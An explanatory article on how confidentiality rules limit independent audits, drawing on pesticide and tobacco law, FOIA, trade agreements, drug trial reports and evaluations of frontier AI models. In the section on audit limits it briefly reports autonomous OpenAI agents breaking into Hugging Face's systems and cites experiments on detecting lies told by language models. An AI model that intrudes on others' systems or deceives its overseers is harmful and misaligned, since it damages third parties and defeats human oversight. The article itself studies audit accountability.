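# Confidentiality carve-outs in independent audits: drugs, voting machines, vehicle emissions, online platforms and frontier AI

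## What independent audits are for and where secrecy limits them

In an independent audit, people whom a company does not control check its product or claims against a stated standard or question. Governments, universities and private firms audit medicines, voting machines, car exhausts and the algorithms behind online platforms, and developers of artificial intelligence have begun to let in outside reviewers. Audit arrangements usually include a confidentiality carve-out, a rule or contract term that lets someone withhold information from the auditor, the regulator or the public despite a duty to disclose it or to submit to an audit. A carve-out may protect a formula, source code or the layout of a security system, but it may also hide the defect the auditor is looking for.

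Independent audits are useful even though a company knows its product better than any outsider and its own tests are often the most detailed that exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Developers cannot foresee every risk that their systems pose to other people, and the staff who judge whether a product is safe work for a firm that wants to sell it. A company can also withhold a bad result. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems across industries, cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

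A regulator's file review has a different weakness, because the official reads what the company chose to submit. Raji and colleagues note that when staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assess medical devices that contain AI, they have largely deferred to the manufacturers' own benchmarks, run on limited past data. An auditor collects evidence that the company did not select. A regulator that sends inspectors or runs its own tests is also auditing. The extra evidence can lead to changes in a product. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models before release, and the developers then addressed them.

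### The basic terms, in a bakery

If a bakery labels its biscuits "free of nuts" and a parents' association pays a laboratory to buy some and test them against a fixed limit for peanut protein, the laboratory is carrying out an independent audit. The bakery's own swabs of its counters are not an independent audit, and neither is a food officer's reading of the cleaning log. Under the convention that Raji and colleagues describe, the swabs would be a first-party audit, a check by a supermarket that buys the biscuits would be second-party, and the laboratory's test would be third-party.

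Most of what the bakery wants to hide is innocent. Its spice mix is a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The price it pays for flour is confidential business information, the wider class of commercial material that agencies may withhold whether or not it is a trade secret. The legal tests for both vary by statute. The design of its tamper-proof seal might fall under a security exemption, which allows information to be withheld because its release could help someone attack or misuse a system.

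The laboratory then writes its report. Redaction is the removal of text from a published document. A black bar shows readers where text is missing; if the bakery closes up the gap instead, the redaction is silent. Blacking out the spice mix does the parents no harm, but removing the sentence saying that almond biscuits go through the same oven on Thursdays is a material redaction, because it hides information on which the audit's conclusion depends. The bakery may also have a right of pre-publication review, which lets it read the report before release and may or may not include a power to redact. A veto is the power to stop publication altogether.

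In AI audits, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews its developer's safety claims. A risk report is the developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work.

### Four points at which a carve-out can act

A carve-out can limit what the auditor may see. A bakery might withhold its cleaning log, and a software company might withhold its code, data or internal messages. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it, ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments. According to Raji and colleagues, nobody independently evaluated the company's data or models.

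Secrecy can limit what the auditor may test. Products bought from a shop make a better sample than products the manufacturer has picked out. An auditor of an AI model may be allowed only to query it from outside, as any customer can, or also to examine the calculations inside it. How much such a limit matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, varying each network's size, the number of queries it could use and its level of access to the audited model's internals. For estimating whether a model's average predictions differed between two groups, more queries and a larger network helped more than internal access. For catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, internal access was decisive.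 For detecting lies by four large language models, only the first layer of internal access was crucial. These were controlled experiments with known answers, which a working auditor seldom has, but they give reason to doubt that every refusal of access does the same harm, and more queries can make up for some refusals.

Secrecy can limit what the auditor may say. The limits can come from redaction rights, nondisclosure agreements and vetoes, or from softer controls. For example, HireVue handled all public communication about ORCAA's findings through its own public relations staff.

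Last, secrecy can limit what the regulator and the public receive, and the two may receive different things. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. The FDA does something similar with high-risk medical devices. It releases nothing about an application until it has made a decision, then publishes a summary and limited data with the confidential parts removed. HireVue asked people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read its audit.

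An audit can be strong on one of these points and very weak on another. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, the sort of access its own employees have. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing and roughly how much the findings depend on it, but they cannot retrace the reasoning that uses it.

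Gender Shades, an audit linked to the advocacy group Algorithmic Justice League, tested commercial face-analysis software under the opposite conditions. Its researchers had no privileged access and needed nobody's permission to publish. An inquiry can also be limited in almost every respect. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Under the terms listed by Goyal and colleagues, the researchers worked through seven questions fixed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from what they wrote.

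### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential, and auditors would probably learn less if they ignored them. A firm that expects an auditor's notes to become public has an incentive to share little and put less in writing. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already open sensitive files, under carefully controlled terms, to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. Secrecy can also reward firms for fixing problems. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the US board that inspects accounting firms does not publish defects that a firm corrects within twelve months.

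A safety rule that forced a company to publish how it built its product would also benefit competitors who had spent nothing on developing it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. The concern has some basis. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary customer access to a model lets people reverse-engineer some of its characteristics, extract training data or train a competing model on its outputs.

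The remaining concern is that disclosure could help attackers. AI developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models to make chemical or biological weapons, and few people outside the companies would want those details published.

All of this supports limiting what the public receives more than limiting what the auditor sees. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, from nursing homes to company accounts, gave auditors some route to information that outsiders could not get. That route can be indirect, as in the face-recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where companies run their models through a purpose-built interface so NIST can measure performance while the models stay protected. Where information is very sensitive, governments have tended to keep the audit but change who conducts it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues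 (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine industries and found that public bodies took more control of auditing where information was sensitive, risks uncertain and claims costly to verify. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies judge the evidence themselves. The study did not measure whether the audits worked.

This answer leaves two difficulties. First, the auditor may leak secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies feared evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to competitors, and that the parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work. Second, the auditor may need the secret information as evidence. A bakery can black out its spice mix without hiding whether its products contain nuts, unless the mix contains ground almonds. Similarly, one person with knowledge of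 past dealings told Reuters that what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with full access may still prefer not to find problems. Raji and colleagues collect the evidence for this, most of which comes from outside technology. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when the government paid them from a common pool than when the audited firms paid them. Car owners who can choose their inspectors pick lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Selling other services to the client also compromises audits, and many people think the consulting fees Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, contributed to accounts that overstated profits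 by $1.5 billion.

Raji and colleagues conclude that audited companies should ideally neither select nor pay their auditors. They add that an audit may be no different in practice from a company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces little consequence afterwards. The evidence for forcing companies to change auditors every few years is weaker, because an auditor who stays longer also comes to understand the company better.

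Public inspectors answer to the public, but Stein and colleagues rate their resources as inflexible. Auditors chosen by the company are quicker to find, but they have an interest in being hired again. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect traditional audit firms to move into auditing online platforms and to bring habits of standardisation, subcontracting and tight deadlines that could crowd out more probing methods. In AI, Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. That addresses one conflict of interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

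### Telling secrecy apart from other faults

When auditors miss a dangerous product, secrecy is an easy suspect, since somebody has nearly always kept something back. Blaming it takes more than showing that a carve-out existed. For any given failure, three questions need answers:

1. What did the company or agency withhold, and under which rule or contract term?
2. Would someone have found, published or acted on the flaw sooner without that rule?
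3. Could another fault explain the failure, such as fraud, an auditor in the audited firm's pay, a predictable test or a vague standard?

It is seldom clear whether someone would have found a flaw sooner without the confidentiality rule. The best evidence is what happened when the material came out. If reviewers found the flaw soon after opening the files, the rule probably delayed its discovery. If outsiders found it without ever getting the files, the rule may have slowed them down but did not stop them. If the regulator had known all along, the auditor's access was not the problem, and the question is why nobody acted or told the public.

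Audits also fail for reasons other than secrecy, and these are common enough to consider each time. A company that falsifies its records can deceive an auditor who has full access. Those being inspected can also prepare when they know an inspection is coming. A study of 205 English hospitals that Raji and colleagues cite found that patients rated wards cleaner during inspection periods. Standards can be so loose that auditors looking at the same facts disagree, as food safety inspectors in another study did 60 percent of the time. Platform auditors face a similar problem, because the British and EU laws that Terzis and colleagues examined require companies to assess their algorithms but do not specify how. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is yet much to audit against for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, since companies do not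 make standardised safety claims and researchers have no settled way of measuring the danger.

Auditors with access to a system sometimes miss a problem because they don't measure it. For years NIST regularly tested face-recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it overlooked that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. NIST began measuring these differences only after outside researchers had published Gender Shades.

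In other cases, secrecy is only partly to blame. Raji and colleagues describe a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose auditors had missed several major violations. According to the study, this was partly because managers had screened the information and the interviews before the auditors got to them. The firm also kept its audits confidential, so other researchers and campaign groups could not check them. Secrecy therefore limited both what the auditors saw and who could correct them. But accepting interviews that management had screened was also a flaw in the auditors' method, and publishing their reports would have exposed that flaw without fixing it.

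## Deciding what may be kept secret and who must justify it

Before an audit begins, lawmakers or the people drafting a contract must decide how to define the information a company may withhold, who has to prove that a document fits the definition, and whether the public interest can ever override a genuine secret. American pesticide law shows why these choices matter, because Congress left the definition open and had to rewrite the law six years later.

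In 1972 Congress allowed pesticide manufacturers to mark parts of their applications as "trade secrets or commercial or financial information" and barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from publishing such material. Congress did not define the phrase, and EPA took it to mean mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Manufacturers sued, and courts ruled that test data on health, safety and the environment could be trade secrets too. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), those rulings prevented EPA from disclosing much of the data on which it had based its pesticide registrations.

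### What counts as a trade secret

The U.S. Code (2021) definition of a trade secret covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information. The owner must guard the information, and its secrecy must give it actual or potential value. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, lists as a third element that the information must actually be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

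None of the three elements depends on subject matter, so a safety test can qualify as a trade secret just as a recipe can. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives examples from AI development that go beyond code. They include a developer's testing procedures, its knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that it has achieved a particular capability, and an evaluator might need any of them.

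The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted in 2016, has nearly the same elements. US and European law differ more in the kind of right they give the owner. Kilic (2024) explains in *Into Uncharted Waters* that US law treats trade secrets as intellectual property, while European countries have traditionally protected them through rules against unfair competition and do not give the owner an exclusive right. American negotiators failed to get trade secrets recognised as property in the World Trade Organization's 1995 intellectual property agreement, which refers only to "undisclosed information".

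The Directive has exceptions for whistleblowing and for disclosures that protect a legitimate interest under EU or national law. It also leaves in place other laws that require companies to give information to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest. A company therefore cannot use the Directive alone to refuse an audit that another statute requires. In the United States, if a trade secret is treated as property, the Constitution forbids the government to take it for public use without paying for it.

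### Exemption 4: from proving harm to proving secrecy

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone else and that is privileged or confidential. The exemption limits what outsiders can learn from a regulator's files, but not what the regulator's own inspectors may see.

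From 1974, courts followed the National Parks case and treated information as confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. limited this test to information that companies had to submit. Information they volunteered was protected if they did not customarily publish it.

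Judges did not always believe predictions of competitive harm. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received annually from the food stamp programme. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the sums. After a two-day trial, the district judge found the alleged harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3 in June 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The majority consulted a dictionary from the 1960s, when Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act, and found that "confidential" meant private or secret, with no mention of competitive harm. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private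 and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The retailers lost under the old test and won under the new one on the same facts. They no longer had to show that disclosure would harm them, only that shops did not publish such figures and that the government had promised to keep them private. Witnesses from three chains and a trade association were enough to establish the custom for the whole industry.

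Regulators can still prevent information from becoming confidential if they act early. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, advised agencies that information loses its confidential character when companies submit it after being told it will be published. The Supreme Court had not decided whether an assurance of privacy is always necessary for confidentiality, so the advice may not survive every challenge, but it is a good reason to settle publication terms before companies submit anything. Companies can also fail to keep information secret because it is not "commercial". In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order to release reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces on that ground, as the National Law Review reported in *Ninth Circuit Affirms Disclosure of EEO-1 Reports Under FOIA* (2025).

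Congress had meanwhile restored a harm requirement through a 2016 amendment, which covers requests made after June of that year and so did not apply to the newspaper's. Under the amendment, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about drug trial reports, the Second Circuit held that the harm must be to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. Loss of confidentiality alone is not enough, since every disclosure would then qualify. The court did not require an estimate of lost value, and it accepted a company executive's account of how competitors could use the material. It also held that the Act has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health.

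The agency has always had the formal burden of justifying a refusal, but the company usually has the evidence. Before 2019, a company that had been compelled to submit information generally needed evidence of substantial competitive harm to keep it secret. After *Argus Leader*, for requests made before the 2016 amendment, it was enough to show that the company kept the information secret and had submitted it under an assurance of privacy. For later requests, someone must also explain what commercial harm disclosure would cause, though the harm need not be large. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, the attorney general told agencies in 2022 to address this harm in their final response letters, so requesters may learn the reason for a refusal.

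### How an early promise limits later laws

Monsanto, a chemical company in Missouri, had spent more than $23.6 million developing the health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to EPA. In 1978 Congress amended the pesticide law so that EPA could publish such data and use them in assessing competitors' applications. Monsanto sued, arguing that this would take its property without compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the data were property insofar as Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. Whether publication would amount to taking them depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed them over, so the Court divided the data by date:

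- **Before 22 October 1972**, the pesticide law did not mention publication of safety data. A general statute punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authority, but that was no promise to Monsanto. In a heavily regulated industry that worried the public, the company should have known that the government might later favour disclosure. Publication would not be a taking.
- **From 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978**, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law guaranteed that EPA would not disclose them. Publishing those data could be a taking.
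- **From 1 October 1978**, the amended law told companies what EPA could publish. Monsanto could accept those terms in exchange for the right to sell its pesticides, and publication would not be a taking.

The Court held that the trial judge had been wrong to block the law, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government for any taking. Hattingh is mistaken in writing that the Court struck down part of the law. The promise made in 1972 therefore did not stop Congress from opening the older files, but it could make opening them expensive. A legislature can change the terms for new submissions at any time, but data already submitted under a generous confidentiality clause may stay protected long after the clause is gone.

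The trial judge had also thought that the public hardly needed the data, because EPA's decision to register a pesticide was enough assurance. By that reasoning, few regulated products would need an independent audit. The Supreme Court held instead that Congress should decide how much disclosure would assure the public that a product was safe and effective.

An explicit promise was decisive in *Monsanto*, but a company can sometimes win without one. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent millions of dollars on their formulas and had tried and failed to reverse-engineer one another's. The state did not dispute that publishing ranked lists would probably reveal the formulas. In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v.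 Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit upheld an order blocking the law by two votes to one.

Wolf and Barzilay (2003), intellectual property lawyers writing for an advocacy foundation that welcomed the result, explain the reasoning in *Court Rejects State Law Compelling Ingredient Disclosure*. By their account, the lead opinion found that the companies could expect secrecy because Massachusetts generally protected trade secrets and the companies had invested heavily before the disclosure law existed. It also found that the state could not make them give up their secrets in order to sell a legal product, and that the state needed to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" to destroy something so valuable.

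This ruling is hard to reconcile with *Monsanto*, which treated permission to sell a pesticide as enough in return for accepting publication. An earlier panel of the same court had followed *Monsanto* and upheld the Massachusetts law. The ruling binds only federal courts in the First Circuit. *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* argues that even the FDA, which holds far more valuable files, could publish safety and efficacy data without owing compensation. Still, the case gives lawmakers a reason to explain how publication would reduce harm and to set the terms early, before companies can claim that they always expected secrecy.

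Texas collected similar brand-by-brand lists but barred publication of trade secrets, so the companies complied without suing. A rule like that would have let Massachusetts study the additives but prevented it from telling smokers what was in a particular brand, which was the law's other purpose.

### Making companies prove their claims

Companies have little reason to limit their secrecy claims if nobody checks them. Hattingh points out that trade-secret status often becomes certain only after litigation, so until then a company has an incentive to treat anything arguable as protected. Several American environmental laws require companies to justify their secrecy claims at the start.

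Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, a business that reports hazardous chemicals may withhold a chemical's specific identity, but it must give the general class and justify the omission to EPA. It must show that it has kept the identity secret, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that nobody could readily discover the identity by reverse engineering. The Supreme Court removed the competitive-harm test from Exemption 4, but the test still applies under the 1986 Act because Congress wrote it into the statute. Members of the public can petition EPA to review a business's claim. Hattingh notes that several states also make companies justify secrecy claims about fracking chemicals.

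Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, in 2016. Most confidentiality claims that a company has to substantiate now expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. EPA must also review a share of new claims without waiting for a challenge.

Lawmakers can instead rule out secrecy for a whole category of information. The Clean Air Act lets a company keep information confidential if it satisfies EPA that publication would reveal trade secrets, but this protection does not cover emission data. A factory therefore cannot keep secret how much pollution it emits, even if the figure would help a competitor. Officials do not have to weigh public health against profit each time someone asks for a measurement.

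The 1978 pesticide amendments define a fixed category of secrets but let EPA override it. EPA may give health, safety and environmental data to qualified requesters even when this reveals trade secrets, but it needs the original submitter's consent to give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies. Manufacturing processes, quality-control processes and some details of inert ingredients stay secret unless EPA first finds that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. These limits remove most of the benefit to competitors while still letting researchers examine the evidence that a pesticide is safe.

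Fixed categories work best when lawmakers know what an auditor will need. Emissions are an easy case because the Clean Air Act exists to control them. For AI it is harder to say in advance which details will matter, so Hattingh prefers a general public-interest exception to trade secrecy, with a right for the state to contest redactions. Such an exception can cover evidence that lawmakers didn't think to list, but someone with enough technical knowledge has to apply it to each document.

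### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

A government may be unable to demand evidence from a foreign company even if the government's own trade secret law would permit it. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines trade agreement clauses in which governments promise not to require "the transfer of, or access to, source code" owned by businesses from the other country. Source code is the instructions that programmers write for a computer. Governments introduced the clauses to stop states from making foreign firms surrender their technology as a condition of doing business.

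Auditors' access to source code under trade agreements depends on the exceptions. The exception in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which Britain has joined, lets governments require changes to source code so that it complies with the law, but does not provide for access to the code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada gives selected public bodies access case by case, which critics say rules out routine checks before a product goes on sale. Britain's agreement with Ukraine goes further, allowing regulators, courts and "designated conformity assessment" bodies to obtain code for an inspection or investigation. But the text does not define those bodies, so a private auditor cannot be sure of qualifying, and the exception does not cover consumer groups or workers' representatives who want to check a system before its introduction.

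The scope of "source code" is also uncertain. Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition, and that a broad one could include algorithms, training data and even the interfaces through which outsiders query a system. If it included the interfaces, a clause meant to protect a program's inner workings could obstruct tests that don't examine those workings. Related clauses on cryptography limit governments' power to demand technical details or to require particular encryption methods.

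These source-code clauses have already influenced legislation. According to Jones and colleagues, the EU narrowed its AI Act during drafting to keep it consistent with its trade commitments. The United States withdrew its support for the clauses in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate, and New Zealand stopped negotiating them. Britain, the EU, Japan and others were still including them in 2024, with wider exceptions. Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove the clauses and rely on trade secret law, partly because the governments that force disclosure have not signed agreements containing them.

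The clauses restrict what governments can compel, so a company may still voluntarily open its code to an auditor. Many agreements also exempt government purchasing, so a public body can demand the code of software it buys. This exemption helps less when the relevant part of the software belongs to a supplier further down the supply chain.

### Why security claims need separate treatment

A company might refuse to release source code because competitors could copy it or because attackers could exploit it. Trade secrecy protects the company's commercial advantage, while a security exemption protects anyone whom an attack or misuse of the system would hurt, including people who have never dealt with the company. A public-interest override that is reasonable for a trade secret could therefore be reckless for a security secret. Hattingh's proposed exception would require developers to disclose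 some trade secrets that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, but would still let them redact material whose release would endanger public safety or national security.

The claims also expire under different conditions. A trade secret can last for decades, but the owner loses the right by publishing the information or sharing it with people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A security claim about a software flaw should usually end once users have installed a fix, even if the details would still embarrass the company. Instructions for making a weapon may stay dangerous after they have lost their commercial value.

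Finally, trade secret claims and security claims need different reviewers. Someone assessing a trade secret must know what competitors already know and what they would gain from disclosure. Someone assessing a security claim must judge what an attacker could do with the information and whether attackers already have it. The executive whose evidence satisfied the Second Circuit had a background in healthcare investment, which suited a dispute about competition but would be little help in judging whether a document exposed a computer system to attack. Companies should therefore state a separate ground for each redaction, so that reviewers do not accept a weak claim because a convincing one accompanies it.

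Cryptographers have long warned against relying on a secret design to keep a product secure, although it is common to claim that such secrecy makes a product harder to attack. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Users can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a design may take years. When NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, now used around the world, it published the candidate designs and invited outside experts to attack them before picking a winner in 2000.

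Secrecy can still help. An attacker who has to reconstruct a design spends time and money, and may give up. The tobacco companies could not copy one another's formulas, despite a strong incentive to do so. But secrecy also keeps out honest reviewers, who are more likely than attackers to obey a legal prohibition. Whether it improves security on balance depends on how easily an attacker could get the design anyway, perhaps by taking apart a purchased product, and on how many flaws the company would find without outside help. If attackers can get the design and reviewers cannot, secrecy probably makes the product less safe.

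The case for secrecy is much stronger for passwords, encryption keys and unrepaired flaws. An auditor seldom needs working passwords, and publishing an unrepaired flaw may help attackers before users can protect themselves. The company can reasonably ask an auditor to delay publishing such a flaw and to read the files under supervision. It has much less reason to refuse access, since somebody has to find the flaw before anyone can repair it.

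## Giving outside reviewers the full evidence: drug trials

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to convince a regulator with results from trials in patients. It describes each trial in a clinical study report, which runs to hundreds or thousands of pages. Doctors usually see only a journal article about the trial, if the company publishes one. For decades, regulators could read the full reports, but independent researchers could not use them to check the regulators' judgement or the companies' advertising.

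### What a clinical study report contains

A study report has the same basic parts as a journal article, plus the protocol (the plan investigators wrote before the trial), the plan for analysing the data, and long tables and listings of results. A reader with the protocol can check whether the company changed its measure of success after seeing the data.

In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) list what they learned from parts of the reports on one influenza drug that they could not have learned from published articles. They learned how many trials the company had run, which reviewers must know to judge whether the published ones are typical. They found serious adverse events in trials whose articles had reported none. They also learned what the placebos contained, and why investigators had counted pneumonia as a complication of influenza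 in some places and as a side effect in others.

Companies gave regulators these reports on the understanding that trade secrets in them would stay confidential. After Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, the FDA maintained that the Act did not cover data on safety and effectiveness. The agency posted its own reviews of selected approved drugs. *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* explains that these reviews included failed trials, because companies tell the FDA which trials they plan to rely on before they run them. Anyone who wanted more had to file a request, which could take months or years.

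Doshi and colleagues learned that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also lacked full reports on at least 15 trials of the influenza drug, apparently because it had never asked for them.

### The Tamiflu reports, 2009–2014

That drug was Tamiflu (oseltamivir), from the Swiss company Roche. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it before the 2009 influenza pandemic, and Britain's health department spent £424 million on it, according to Testing Treatments' *Tamiflu*. American, European and Australian health agencies said the drug would prevent complications such as pneumonia. Most, perhaps all, of these claims came from a single 2003 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled ten of Roche's own trials and concluded that Tamiflu reduced both complications and hospital admissions.

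The FDA knew of the same ten trials and disagreed. It made Roche state on the label that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and in 2000 it cited the company for claiming otherwise. But it never publicly challenged the US health department or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when they made the same claim.

In 2009 researchers from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, were updating their review of influenza drugs and asked Roche for the data behind a meta-analysis. Roche replied in October that it had already given another independent group access and that the two projects might conflict. It also offered a contract that would have required the reviewers to keep all the data and the contract's existence secret. The reviewers refused because they could not publish a transparent review without saying what their evidence was or where it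 came from.

After the reviewers raised their doubts in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Roche promised in December to release "full study reports" on the ten trials within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, which the reviewers eventually realised were only parts of the reports. Over the next year and a half, Roche questioned the reviewers' independence and complained that they had copied journalists into emails. It also told them they had all the data they needed, and finally said that detailed review was the job of regulators. The reviewers meanwhile asked EMA, which sent them tens of thousands of pages in 2011. They concluded from these pages that the evidence did not support the earlier claims of effectiveness.

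Roche gave way in April 2013 and offered researchers reports on all 74 Tamiflu trials it had sponsored (Cohen 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). The company would release the reports in stages, after editing each one to protect patients and "legitimate commercial interests". Its competitor GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had already decided to release 30 reports on a similar drug, Relenza.

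The finished review appeared the following year. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, obtained 107 study reports and formally analysed 46 trials, 20 of them on Tamiflu with 9,623 participants. For adults who took Tamiflu to treat influenza, they found the following differences from placebo:

| Outcome | Effect of Tamiflu |
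|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | 16.8 hours shorter (6.3 days instead of 7) |
| Hospital admission | No significant difference |
| Serious complications | No significant difference |
| Pneumonia that nobody had verified | One fewer case per 100 people treated |
| Nausea | One more case per 28 people treated |
| Vomiting | One more case per 22 people treated |

Otherwise healthy children who took Tamiflu for influenza recovered about 29 hours sooner, but the drug made one in 19 vomit. When people took it to prevent influenza, one in 33 avoided symptoms they would otherwise have had, while about one in 94 had an additional psychiatric event.

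The pneumonia result disappeared in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, and no trial had defined pneumonia. The study reports therefore showed that the trials could not establish whether Tamiflu prevented it, and so could not support the confident claims that governments had repeated. The trials also could not rule out a small benefit on hospital admissions, because few participants went to hospital and the margin of error was nearly one percentage point in either direction.

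### What later analyses of Tamiflu found

*Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) used data on individual patients from nine Roche trials and found fewer hospital admissions among people on Tamiflu. It concentrated on people with confirmed influenza. Among them, 0.6 percent of those on Tamiflu went to hospital, against 1.7 percent of those on placebo. A foundation that had received an unrestricted grant from Roche paid for the work. *Antiviral Medications for Treatment of Nonsevere Influenza* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), funded by the World Health Organization, pooled 73 trials of several drugs and found that Tamiflu made little or no difference to hospital admissions.

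Much of the disagreement is about which patients to count. The Cochrane reviewers counted everyone who had entered the trials, including people whose fever had another cause, even though an influenza drug could hardly help them. They did so because the trials identified infected patients partly by a rise in their antibodies, and Jefferson and colleagues found that people on Tamiflu were less likely to show this rise. If the drug lowers antibody production, some infected patients in the Tamiflu group would be classed as uninfected, and if they were left out, the two groups would no longer be similar.

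The two sides are close on the main benefit. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that meta-analyses generally agree that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day in healthy adults and adolescents. It also reports that observational studies consistently suggest fewer deaths among severely ill patients, a question that no randomised trials could answer, and recommends keeping stockpiles for such patients. Opening the files allowed people outside Roche and the regulators to argue about the actual trials, though it did not end the argument about Tamiflu.

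### Checking a published trial against its data: Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, later part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. Study 329 randomly assigned 275 adolescents to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. A 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective in this age group.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using the outcomes specified in its protocol. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Paroxetine also increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Readers with the trial data would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from readers who had only the article.

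GSK approved the researchers' analysis plan and let them work on the data through its remote system. They also saw the original case report forms, on which investigators record what happens to each patient, for 34 percent of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that these forms allowed them to reclassify events such as suicidal behaviour that the original investigators had labelled "mood lability". Classifying harms takes judgement, and two of the reanalysts disclosed that they had worked for people suing GSK or for their lawyers. The finding that paroxetine did not work is less open to the objection of bias, since it rests on outcomes fixed before the trial began.

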